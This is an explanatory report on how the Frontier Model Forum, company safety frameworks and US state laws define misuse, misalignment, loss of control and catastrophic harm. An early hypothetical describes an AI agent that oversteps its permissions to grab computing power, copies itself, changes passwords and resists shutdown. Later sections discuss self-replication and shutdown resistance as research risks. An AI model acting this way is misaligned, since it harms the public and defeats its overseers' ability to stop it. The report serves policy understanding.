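# How industry AI safety bodies define misuse, catastrophic harm and loss of control

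## The industry bodies and the basic terms

An industry safety body is an organisation, funded or run mainly by AI companies, that publishes shared definitions, practices or tests for AI safety. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. It deals with frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Its staff and members work out which dangers of these models need special handling, what to call those dangers, and what a company should do about them before releasing a model.

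Guidance from an industry body is agreed by several companies but does not have the force of law. A company's own safety policy, by contrast, covers only that company, which can rewrite it at any time. *Published company policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. A government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, answers to a state and runs its own tests on companies' models. A law binds companies whether or not they agreed to it, and a regulator or court can punish a breach.

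### The Frontier Model Forum

The four founders announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the dated list in the FMF's *Publications*. Membership seems to have stayed at six. Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, testified to a US House subcommittee in June 2026, and *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) names the same six firms. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members.

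The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires any firm that joins to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The firm must also publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, have a review process that can delay or suspend a release, support outside research and evaluations, and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years.

For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms all other models that have been in wide deployment for at least 12 months, judged by ordinary benchmarks or by tests of high-risk abilities. A firm can therefore qualify even if its newest model trails the market leader's, provided that its model beats everything that was already in wide use a year earlier. The FMF made the definition broad to bring in more firms. Lawmakers have instead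 set computing thresholds, which *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives as 10^25 operations in EU law and 10^26 in the laws of California and New York. A model that needed unusually little computing for its ability could meet the FMF's definition but fall below both legal thresholds.

The first of the FMF's three mandates is to identify best practices and support the development of standards. By the end of July 2026, it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports on subjects ranging from biosafety thresholds to the security of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision).

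The Frontier Model Forum's second mandate is to advance the science of AI safety, which it does largely by paying for research. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes a $12 million AI Safety Fund that the four founders and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant went towards the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help someone fix problems in laboratory work on viruses.

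The third mandate is information sharing. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share what they learn about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". A vulnerability might be a jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request that gets past a model's safeguards. Threats include attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy as examples.

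The FMF has a small budget, funded by members' fees. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Each member also supplies one person to the board. The FMF is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business associations, though it has a policy against lobbying.

### The other bodies

Other organisations with wider or different memberships do related work. MLCommons, which has more than 125 members (MLCommons, *Our Members*), builds benchmarks and datasets, including measurements of AI risk and reliability. The Coalition for Secure AI, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies launched in 2024, publishes guidance on protecting AI systems from attack. Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, but its members now also include charities and universities. IBM and Meta started the AI Alliance in December 2023 to promote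 open AI development. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance brings companies together with state-backed research institutes, so "industry body" describes it less well than it describes the FMF. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

### One cyberattack, four descriptions

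Many of the terms these bodies use depend on who intended what. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a city water company's computers and stops the pumps, leaving the city without running water for three days. The right name for this event can change even if the damage stays the same.

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The attack is misuse if a criminal gang told the agent to carry it out and then demanded a ransom. In that case, the agent did what its user wanted. Misuse of AI for cyberattacks already happens. Meserole testified that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced agents at several stages of their operations, and that fairly unsophisticated criminals were making money from AI-generated ransomware.

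The pumps could also stop without the gang. Suppose an engineer at the water company asks the agent to attack a practice copy of the pump controls to look for weak points, but types in the address of the real controls by mistake. The agent attacks that address. This is an accident, because nobody wanted the pumps to stop and the agent did as its user asked.

Suppose instead that the engineer makes no mistake and asks for a routine report on water use. The agent runs short of computing power and breaks into the control system to get more, although its developer had trained it to stay within the permissions its users give it. The break-in stops the pumps. This is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developer did not intend. The word does not imply a wish to do harm, and here the agent was only trying to finish a report.

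The last version starts the same way, but the staff notice the break-in and try to shut the agent down. They fail because it has copied itself to other machines and changed the passwords, and whenever they delete one copy, another restarts the attack. This is loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Definitions differ on how severe and lasting the loss has to be, so three days of failed shutdowns might meet one definition but not another.

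Loss of control concerns what people are still able to do, whereas terms such as misuse concern what somebody intended, so the categories can overlap. If a gang released an agent that it had built to resist shutdown, the result would be both misuse and loss of control. A misaligned agent, on the other hand, might do its damage in a minute and then stop when someone shuts it down, in which case nobody would have lost control for long. "Catastrophic harm" describes the size of the harm and means harm above a stated level of deaths or economic damage. That level varies between bodies and laws, and any of these kinds of incident could fall above or below it.

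### The Seoul commitments

Companies use these terms in frontier AI frameworks, their published policies for finding, testing and limiting the most severe risks of their models. Many documents call them "frontier AI safety frameworks" or "safety policies". METR and Anthropic both published early versions of the idea in September 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* similarly recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance, attach specific safeguards to each, and be ready to pause if the safeguards are missing. But few companies had a framework by the spring of 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) names three companies with detailed frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

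The practice spread through a promise that companies made to governments. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the UK and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists all six FMF members, two of which had joined the day before, along with firms that have never been members, such as xAI, Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI.

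*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), kept in the policy archive AGORA, commits each company to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how it would keep its models below them. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep it below the thresholds, and to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

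The text sets no common threshold and no penalty for breaking its terms. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that may include its home government. By contrast, 27 nations at Seoul agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Even so, the promise had an effect. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum counted 12 developers with published frameworks, ten of them among the original 16 signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their frameworks before Seoul, so the commitments can account for at most seven of those ten, including those of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The other six signatories were slower. In December 2025 METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still had no framework from Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or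 Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

### How a framework works

In November 2024, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) published *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a template based on the commitments AI companies made at that year's Seoul summit.

The company starts with a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. The gang has to find a way into the network, exploit a weakness, move from the office computers to the pump controls, and know enough about the controls to stop the pumps. Experts go through these steps and ask where the gang would get stuck without AI. Uplift is the extra ability an AI system gives the gang beyond what other tools already give. The FMF's template covers threats from CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. It mentions increasingly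 autonomous systems as a possible addition, but in 2024 the FMF saw no broad consensus on what further risks to include.

The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could enable severe harm if released without further safeguards. In the water company example, this might be the ability to get through a poorly defended utility's network without expert help. The threshold uses ability as a stand-in for risk. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) accepts that a company could instead estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be, but ability is easier to measure before release, since the likelihood of an attack depends on criminal gangs, which nobody can survey. However, a capability threshold doesn't account for how many people would attempt an attack. The FMF's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) concedes that setting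 thresholds is hard while the understanding of AI risk is still "nascent".

The company then tests the model. In the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) template, this happens before the company adds safeguards, so the result indicates what someone could do with the model if they stole it or had a working jailbreak. One method in the FMF's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) is to compare the new model with one the company has already evaluated. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, the company can infer that it poses less biological risk.

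This inference depends on the quality of the benchmark. Meserole warned that many public cyber benchmarks were close to saturation, the point at which models score so highly that the tests can barely measure further gains. Anthropic's model Mythos had completed every task in one of them, CyBench. A perfect score shows that a model can do the hardest task, but not how much more it can do. Results also go out of date as a developer improves a model, so the FMF suggests that companies decide in advance how often to retest, for instance after every twofold or fourfold increase in the relevant capabilities.

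A model that reaches the threshold needs mitigations, which are measures that make harm less likely or less severe. Some are meant to stop the gang from stealing the model and running it without restrictions. Others apply once customers have access. The company can train the model to refuse to help with an attack and monitor its use for signs of one.

Finally, the company judges the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the mitigations in place. A model that crosses a capability threshold may still go on sale, because crossing it only triggers the need for safeguards. Under the Seoul commitments, a company goes ahead if it assesses that the residual risk is below the level it has declared intolerable. A model that is able to break into a water company can therefore be released if its developer concludes that the refusals and monitoring will stop the gang. Otherwise, under the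 FMF's template, the developer restricts further development and public deployment until it has safeguards that work. The developer makes this judgement about its own product, though the Seoul commitments require it to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

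## The four tests that put a risk on the list

A framework limits only the dangers that its company has decided to put in it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers the catastrophic risks that the company ranks highest, and leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on how AI affects society. In June 2025 the FMF explained how its members choose which risks get this stricter treatment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives four features that make a risk suitable for a framework. Members can also use them as tests when a new danger turns up:

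1. Heightened marginal risk. The model makes the danger greater than existing tools, such as search engines, already do.
2. Severity and scale. The harm could reach many people or do very large economic damage.
3. Credibility. Someone can describe a believable route from the model to the harm, even if it is an unlikely one.
4. Velocity and irreversibility. The harm could happen at once, or people might be unable to undo it.

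The FMF took the idea of a separate tier from nuclear energy, finance and national security, which all distinguish the risks that ordinary management can handle from those that need exceptional precautions. For an AI company, these precautions include holding back a model or stopping work on it, which would be out of proportion for most product flaws. The FMF also argues that governments broadly agree about the worst dangers, and that international law already deals with some of them, whereas views of other AI harms vary more with culture.

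### The three domains

The FMF reports an emerging consensus on three risk domains, including CBRN weapons and advanced cyber threats. For CBRN weapons, a model could supply specialist knowledge, identify new agents or improve production methods. The main worry is that people with few resources would gain abilities that only a small number of well-resourced states have had. A model could also help cyber attackers find weaknesses and hit several critical systems at once.

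The FMF calls the remaining domain advanced autonomous behaviour. It covers AI systems that act against human intentions, perhaps to pursue aims that emerged during training. It also covers systems that automate AI research so quickly that governments and companies cannot keep up. The FMF describes these risks as "entirely novel", with no historical precedents and no established way to assess them.

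Every FMF member's framework covers at least two of the three domains, but a company can leave one out. The framework Meta published in February 2025 covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, but not autonomous behaviour. A company also does not have to cover all of CBRN. Meta's framework omitted nuclear and radiological weapons, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved them to a list of research subjects, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. The FMF's six members are also only half of the twelve developers whose policies METR has compared.

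### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Whether a model adds risk depends on what its developer compares it with. Suppose a new model can guide a beginner through a break-in at a water company, but a rival's model, free to download, has been able to do the same for six months. The new model gives the beginner a great deal of uplift compared with the tools of 2023, but none compared with the tools of today.

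The comparison with 2023 uses a fixed baseline, which stays at one date. This gives a company a clear and consistent standard. But the FMF warns that a company with a fixed baseline may fall behind rivals that take fewer precautions, and may be unable to keep to it without industry-wide or international standards. A fixed baseline also does not account for changes unrelated to AI. For example, cheaper laboratory equipment would make some attacks easier regardless of what the models can do.

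The comparison with today's tools uses a moving baseline. A reasonable argument for this is that if criminals can already download a rival's model, a company that withholds its own gives up the benefits and prevents little harm. In June 2025, most of the FMF's members used a moving baseline for at least part of their assessment.

| Company | Baseline reported by the FMF in June 2025 | Type |
|---|---|---|
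| Anthropic | The tools of 2023, when it first assesses a model without safeguards. It may reconsider the safeguards it requires if a rival passes the same capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones. | Fixed, then moving |
| OpenAI | It may adjust its safeguards if another company releases a similarly capable system without comparable protections. | Moving |
| Google | Its adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt them. It may adjust security if widely available models have similar abilities and have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. | Moving |
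| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information, including models that anyone can download. | Moving |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other companies' frontier models. | Moving |
| Amazon | Publicly available research and existing tools. | Moving |

OpenAI uses both fixed and moving baselines. To decide whether a risk belongs in its framework, it asks whether someone could cause the harm without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021. It also uses a 2021 baseline to judge whether a model gives a beginner meaningful help with a known biological or chemical weapon. For AI that speeds up AI research, it compares the model with the output of OpenAI's researchers in 2024. It uses a moving baseline later, when deciding how strong its safeguards must be.

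OpenAI's conditions for weakening its safeguards are also looser than the Frontier Model Forum's account of them. According to the Forum, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's own text, the company must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but only "assess" that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously, the company had ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

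Meta has since changed its baseline. Its February 2025 framework counted an outcome as "net new" if nobody could achieve it with existing tools and resources, including other frontier models. A danger could therefore stop qualifying as soon as one company released a model that made it possible. The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, uses what people could do without any general-purpose AI as the baseline, so a rival's release no longer changes it. Improvements in other tools still can.

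Anthropic replaced the policy that the FMF had described in February 2026. The new version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, said they would rather see a company be honest about its constraints than retain promises it would not follow in practice. But they were concerned that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. When companies tie their safeguards to those of their rivals, a change at one company can give others grounds to change theirs.

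### Risk creep

A moving baseline can hide a large increase in risk that builds up in small steps. The FMF calls this "risk creep". Suppose that the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 0.1% a year and that each new model raises it by a tenth. After the first model the chance is 0.11%, and after the second it is 0.121%. After *n* models it is

0.1% × 1.1ⁿ

which comes to about 0.26% after ten. In the long run, that is the difference between one catastrophe in a thousand years and one in about 390.

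Each developer in this example compares its model with the world as it was the day before release and finds that the risk has risen by 10%, which doesn't look alarming. If every developer had promised to add safeguards whenever a model raised the risk by more than 25%, none would have to add them. With a fixed baseline, the developer of the third model would have to, because the risk would by then be 33% above where it started. By the eighth model, the risk would have more than doubled.

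Each model also adds more risk than the one before. The first adds 0.01 percentage points and the tenth adds almost 0.024, although both raise the risk by a tenth. If one such model came out each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over the decade would be about 1.7%, compared with 1.0% if the yearly risk had stayed the same.

A single reckless release can have a similar effect. Suppose one company releases a model with no safeguards and the yearly risk jumps from 0.1% to 0.5%. A more careful company then releases a model that adds 0.05 percentage points. This increases the risk by a tenth, whereas it would have increased it by half before the reckless release, even though the model adds the same number of percentage points in both cases.

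These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones precisely enough to detect a rise of a tenth. That makes the problem worse for a company with a moving baseline, because it has to detect each small increase separately, while a company with a fixed baseline only has to detect the total.

The FMF leaves the choice of baseline open. One approach it suggests is for each developer to keep its safety standards at least as strict as the industry's at the time, and to share enough information about its safeguards for others to do the same. This would stop any one company from having weaker standards than the rest, but all of them could still lower their standards together. The promise by OpenAI and Anthropic to remain more protective than a less careful rival has a similar weakness, because a company could keep it with very few safeguards if the rival had none.

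### How severe is severe enough

The FMF has no standard figure for severity and acknowledges that developers do not share one. It describes catastrophic potential as severe harm to many people or economic damage in the "tens of billions of dollars". For comparison, it cites the UK's National Risk Register, which defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. FEMA, the US emergency agency, gives no number and refers to "extraordinary levels" of casualties, damage or disruption.

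OpenAI sets its level higher. Its Preparedness Framework counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company still used this framework in September 2026, when it judged that its model Astra had reached the top threshold for cybersecurity. But a revision is coming. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that recent progress called for an approach that goes beyond the current framework.

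American state laws set much lower thresholds. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

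New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment lowered the number of people to "more than 50". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's and California's definitions of catastrophic risk as the same. New York's governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

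OpenAI now has a second definition, written to comply with such laws. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in one incident. OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. If "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, that framework's threshold is 40 times as high for deaths and 200 times as high for damage.

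A hypothetical case illustrates these differences. An AI agent shuts down the water supply across a whole region during a heatwave. Sixty people die, and the damage comes to $12 billion (roughly £9 billion).

| Definition | People harmed | Damage | Does the event qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | "Many people", no number | Tens of billions of dollars | Unclear |
| UK National Risk Register | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds | No |
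| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Yes, if the model's conduct is on the list |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Yes, if the model's conduct is on the list |

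The event may or may not qualify under the FMF's wording. Most readers would probably take "tens of billions" to start at about $20 billion, so $12 billion falls short, but it is unclear whether 60 deaths counts as severe harm to "many people". A cyberattack that caused $50 billion of damage and killed nobody would meet the FMF's figure and the UK register's but fall well below the level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

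Under the two state laws, whether the attack qualifies also depends on how much control people had over the model. An attack that the agent planned and carried out alone qualifies. If a gang's hackers directed every step and used the model as an assistant, the attack arguably does not qualify, however many people died, because SB 53 covers cyberattacks only where the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Help with a CBRN weapon counts even if people supervise the model throughout.

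SB 53 also has a marginal-risk test. It excludes harm from information that is already public in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer therefore cannot defend its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions. Meta's second framework makes a similar distinction.

The figures are partly a product of negotiation. An early California State Assembly committee analysis describes a version of SB 53 that set the threshold at 100 people, while a later Assembly analysis gives 50. Neither number follows from the technology. The FMF says that developers cannot decide by themselves how much risk is acceptable, and that the decision needs public debate.

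Some of the gap between companies' and legislators' thresholds makes sense, because they use them for different purposes. A company uses its definition to choose which kinds of danger to prepare for, based on the worst plausible case of each. Cyberattacks as a whole can therefore meet OpenAI's definition even though the attack on the water supply would not. California also uses its definition to decide which incidents a developer must report. A developer must tell the state within 15 days of discovering that harm from a catastrophic risk has occurred. A threshold of several thousand deaths would be too high for that purpose, since legislators want to hear about smaller disasters before a larger one happens.

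### A credible pathway

To decide whether a harm is credible, companies use threat modelling, which the FMF says developers adapted from cybersecurity and national security. Analysts can work backwards from a harm, such as the release of a biological weapon or a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask where a model would help. They can also work forwards from something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software, and ask how someone could misuse it or how it could cause harm by accident. The FMF recommends doing both. Working backwards from familiar disasters could miss a new kind of harm, while working forwards from every ability of a general-purpose model would produce far more scenarios than anyone could test.

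Analysts then fill in the details. They survey specialists and hold workshops for AI researchers and experts in fields such as biosecurity. They study how people misused comparable technologies, forecast when models will gain particular abilities, and run tabletop exercises in which participants talk through an attack as if it were happening. A broad worry about chemical weapons might become a scenario in which people with low or moderate skill make a known chemical agent. The finished scenario specifies the tasks the attackers must complete, the model abilities they would use and the other tools they would need.

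Meta's February 2025 framework shows how a company turns this into a test. Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome and writes threat scenarios, each describing an essential part of the route to it. It then identifies the abilities a model would need for that part and checks whether its own model has them. If the model cannot do the essential part, Meta concludes that nobody can use it to bring about the outcome, because a barrier remains. If the model can, Meta pauses development and looks for barriers further along the route.

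This reasoning depends on how well Meta has identified the possible routes to harm. Attackers might find a way around the step that Meta thought was essential, or hire a specialist to carry out that step for them. In its second framework, Meta concedes that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario.

Threat modelling rarely produces a reliable probability. Engineers at a nuclear plant can estimate the chance of an accident from how often pumps and valves have failed, but AI developers have no such records for attacks that have never happened. The Frontier Model Forum notes that most of the developers' estimates are therefore qualitative, and that any numbers they give often come from expert opinion.

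Multiplying expert guesses makes the uncertainty much larger. Suppose an attack has five steps and experts put an attacker's chance of completing each one between 20% and 60%. The attack succeeds about 0.03% of the time if all five chances are 20%, and about 8% of the time if all five are 60%, which is 243 times as often. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, though an attacker skilled enough to manage one is more likely to manage the next. And unlike faulty equipment, attackers can change their plans when they meet an obstacle.

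For these reasons, companies usually describe levels of ability in words. Meta said in 2025 that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to give definitive figures for uplift, so senior staff make the final judgement with expert advice. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it estimates the probability and severity of some harms, but its published risk tiers describe in words what a model can do.

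Under the credibility test, the FMF accepts improbable scenarios if the harm would be large enough. It asks developers to allow for realistic advances in AI without becoming "overly speculative", but does not say where realistic advances end and speculation begins. The evidence has changed quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity. Seventeen months later, the company judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) says that frontier AI risks that used to be hypothetical are now documented, and gives unauthorised access to outside databases as an example.

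### Speed and irreversibility

A risk passes the test of velocity and irreversibility if it has either property. The attack on the water supply passes because it is fast, even though engineers could mostly reverse it by restarting the pumps. A pandemic from an engineered virus would take weeks to spread, but it passes because nobody could recall the virus.

The FMF's explanation suggests that the test is meant to identify harms that a company could not notice in time to change or withdraw the model before most of the damage was done. The FMF says that these risks typically lack adequate warning signs, so developers may not have time to react. Monitoring after release might be enough for harms that a company could catch in time, but for the rest it has to act before release. Read literally, the test would exclude very little, because death is irreversible and any risk that kills people would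 qualify. The severity test already covers deaths.

Whether a harm can be reversed can depend on how a company releases a model. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a customer within minutes. If it has let the public download the model, it cannot get the copies back, and a harm it could otherwise have stopped may become irreversible.

Slow harms are the most likely to fail these tests. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may unfold gradually or be partly reversible, and leaves them to other safety processes. Such a harm could end up larger than a sudden one and still fall outside Meta's framework.

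### Do the tests choose the list?

The order of events suggests that the four tests describe a list the companies had already drawn up, rather than select the risks on it. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in late 2023, and the FMF's template of November 2024 already covered CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. In February 2025, Meta set out its criteria for including a risk, which were that it be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". These correspond closely to the FMF's four tests. OpenAI adopted a similar set that April and credited Meta's framework as an influence. The FMF published its version in June, with the stated aim of examining the rationale for including only certain risks and surveying what developers were already doing.

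Nearly identical tests have also produced different lists. In early 2025, OpenAI's framework listed AI that speeds up AI research and Meta's did not, though they were published about ten weeks apart. Meta later added loss of control. It kept the names of its four criteria but had revised its definition of "net new". Meta may have added the risk because of new evidence or because it changed its mind about what it should cover.

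Advanced autonomous behaviour is the hardest domain to fit to the tests because the pathway to harm is so vague. OpenAI includes AI self-improvement on the grounds that a rapid acceleration could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", but does not name them. Meta says it will not try to list the catastrophes that could follow from loss of control, since many may be impossible to foresee. Instead, it looks for failures of existing controls and assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. Both positions are defensible, since a danger can be serious before anyone can describe exactly how it would unfold. A company that demanded as much detail here as it does for a chemical weapon might have to leave the domain out.

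OpenAI keeps some autonomous behaviour off its main list because it considers the threat models too immature. A model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown is instead on a separate research list, for dangers that do not yet meet all five of OpenAI's criteria. The fifth criterion is that the company must be able to measure the relevant ability. This makes the framework easier to run, but a serious risk can stay off the main list simply because nobody has designed a good test for it.

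Fraud raises a similar difficulty. Meta's second framework includes scams large enough to cause major financial losses or casualties. The harm would presumably build up over months and across thousands of victims, some of whom might get their money back, so it looks like the gradual, partly reversible harm that Meta says may fail its criteria. SB 53 would probably not count it either, because the law requires the damage to come from a single incident.

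The main evidence that the tests affect which risks are listed is what companies have removed. When OpenAI introduced its criteria, it dropped persuasion from the framework because the risk did not fit them. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list and split its old category of model autonomy into parts, and only self-improvement kept full status. If the criteria just described the existing list, OpenAI would have had no reason to change it. The company may have wanted to drop persuasion anyway and written criteria that let it do so. Nobody outside OpenAI can rule that out, but the same suspicion would apply to any rule a company writes for itself.

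The order of events is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people often work out a general rule from clear cases and then apply it to doubtful ones. Doctors recognised many diseases before they agreed on diagnostic criteria, and the criteria still helped them diagnose later patients. The FMF intends its tests to work this way, and recommends them for deciding whether a newly identified risk warrants formal inclusion. Meta likewise promises to include any other risk it finds through threat modelling that meets all four criteria.

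On balance, the tests are better at keeping risks out than at deciding what goes in. They give clear reasons for treating a chemical weapon differently from an offensive joke, and an outsider can use them to argue that a company has left something out. They help much less with risks between those extremes, because the FMF gives no number for severity, no fixed baseline and no standard for what counts as credible. Its report also has no worked example of a risk that failed the tests. A fairer trial would give several independent panels the same unfamiliar risks and check whether they sorted them the same way.

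OpenAI's two frameworks come close to such a trial, because the same company assessed persuasion for two purposes. Under its own criteria, OpenAI decided that persuasion did not belong on the list. But the Frontier Governance Framework, which also has to satisfy the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risk categories, alongside cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control.

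## How misuse is defined for weapons and cyberattacks

A company that sets a threshold for misuse has to specify who gets help from the model, how much difference the help makes, and what it lets them do. The same model can be above or below the threshold depending on these choices. A chatbot that explains a standard laboratory technique might help a first-year student a great deal and an experienced virologist not at all. But the virologist might need only a little help to do something far more dangerous than the student could.

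### Biological and chemical weapons

Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) agree most closely about biology. The FMF's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a core threshold that all six members' frameworks contained in slightly different forms. A model crosses it if it can help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat significantly more than the other resources they could use. The help might be specialist knowledge, troubleshooting or step-by-step instruction. It counts if it meaningfully reduces the skill, resources or time normally needed.

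The table splits the members' thresholds of May 2025 into the three parts. Anthropic has since rewritten both of its own.

| Company and level | Who gets help | How much | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | "Material uplift" beyond public research and tools | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic science or engineering background | "Significantly assist" | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons |
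| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | "Substantially uplift" | Develop CBRN weapons, for example by designing new ones |
| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | "Significantly assist" | Cause mass casualties |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | "Sufficient" ability to succeed | Carry out complex chemical and biological work |
| Microsoft, high | Experts, or people with a science education | "Meaningful uplift" | New threats for experts, known threats for the others |
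| Microsoft, critical | Experts, or people with little skill | "Meaningful uplift" for experts, "significantly" lower barriers for the others | Highly dangerous new threats for experts, known threats for the others |
| OpenAI, high | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" help beyond the tools of 2021 | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, critical | Experts, or nobody | Enough to "enable" an expert, or to do all the work | A highly dangerous new threat for experts, or the full production of a threat without human intervention |

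The companies define a beginner differently. OpenAI's "novice" has some relevant technical background and so is closer to Microsoft's medium-skilled person than to its low-skilled one. Read literally, Amazon's non-expert could be a professor of physics. Google DeepMind specifies the person's resources but not their skill. Anthropic gave the most detail, assuming attackers with funding and up to a year to spend on the project.

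Attackers need a laboratory and dangerous materials, as well as information, to produce a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when a company should investigate further or add safeguards.

### Known agents and new ones

The members fully agree only that measuring help for beginners is important. Several also set a level for helping experts who want to make something new. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) names the two dangers separately. A model lowers barriers to entry if it lets more people do what specialists can already do, and raises the ceiling of harm if it lets even skilled people do what was once impractical or impossible.

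Governments can prepare for known agents by stockpiling treatments and watching for suspicious orders of materials. A new agent might get past these measures, but far fewer people have the training and equipment to try to make one.

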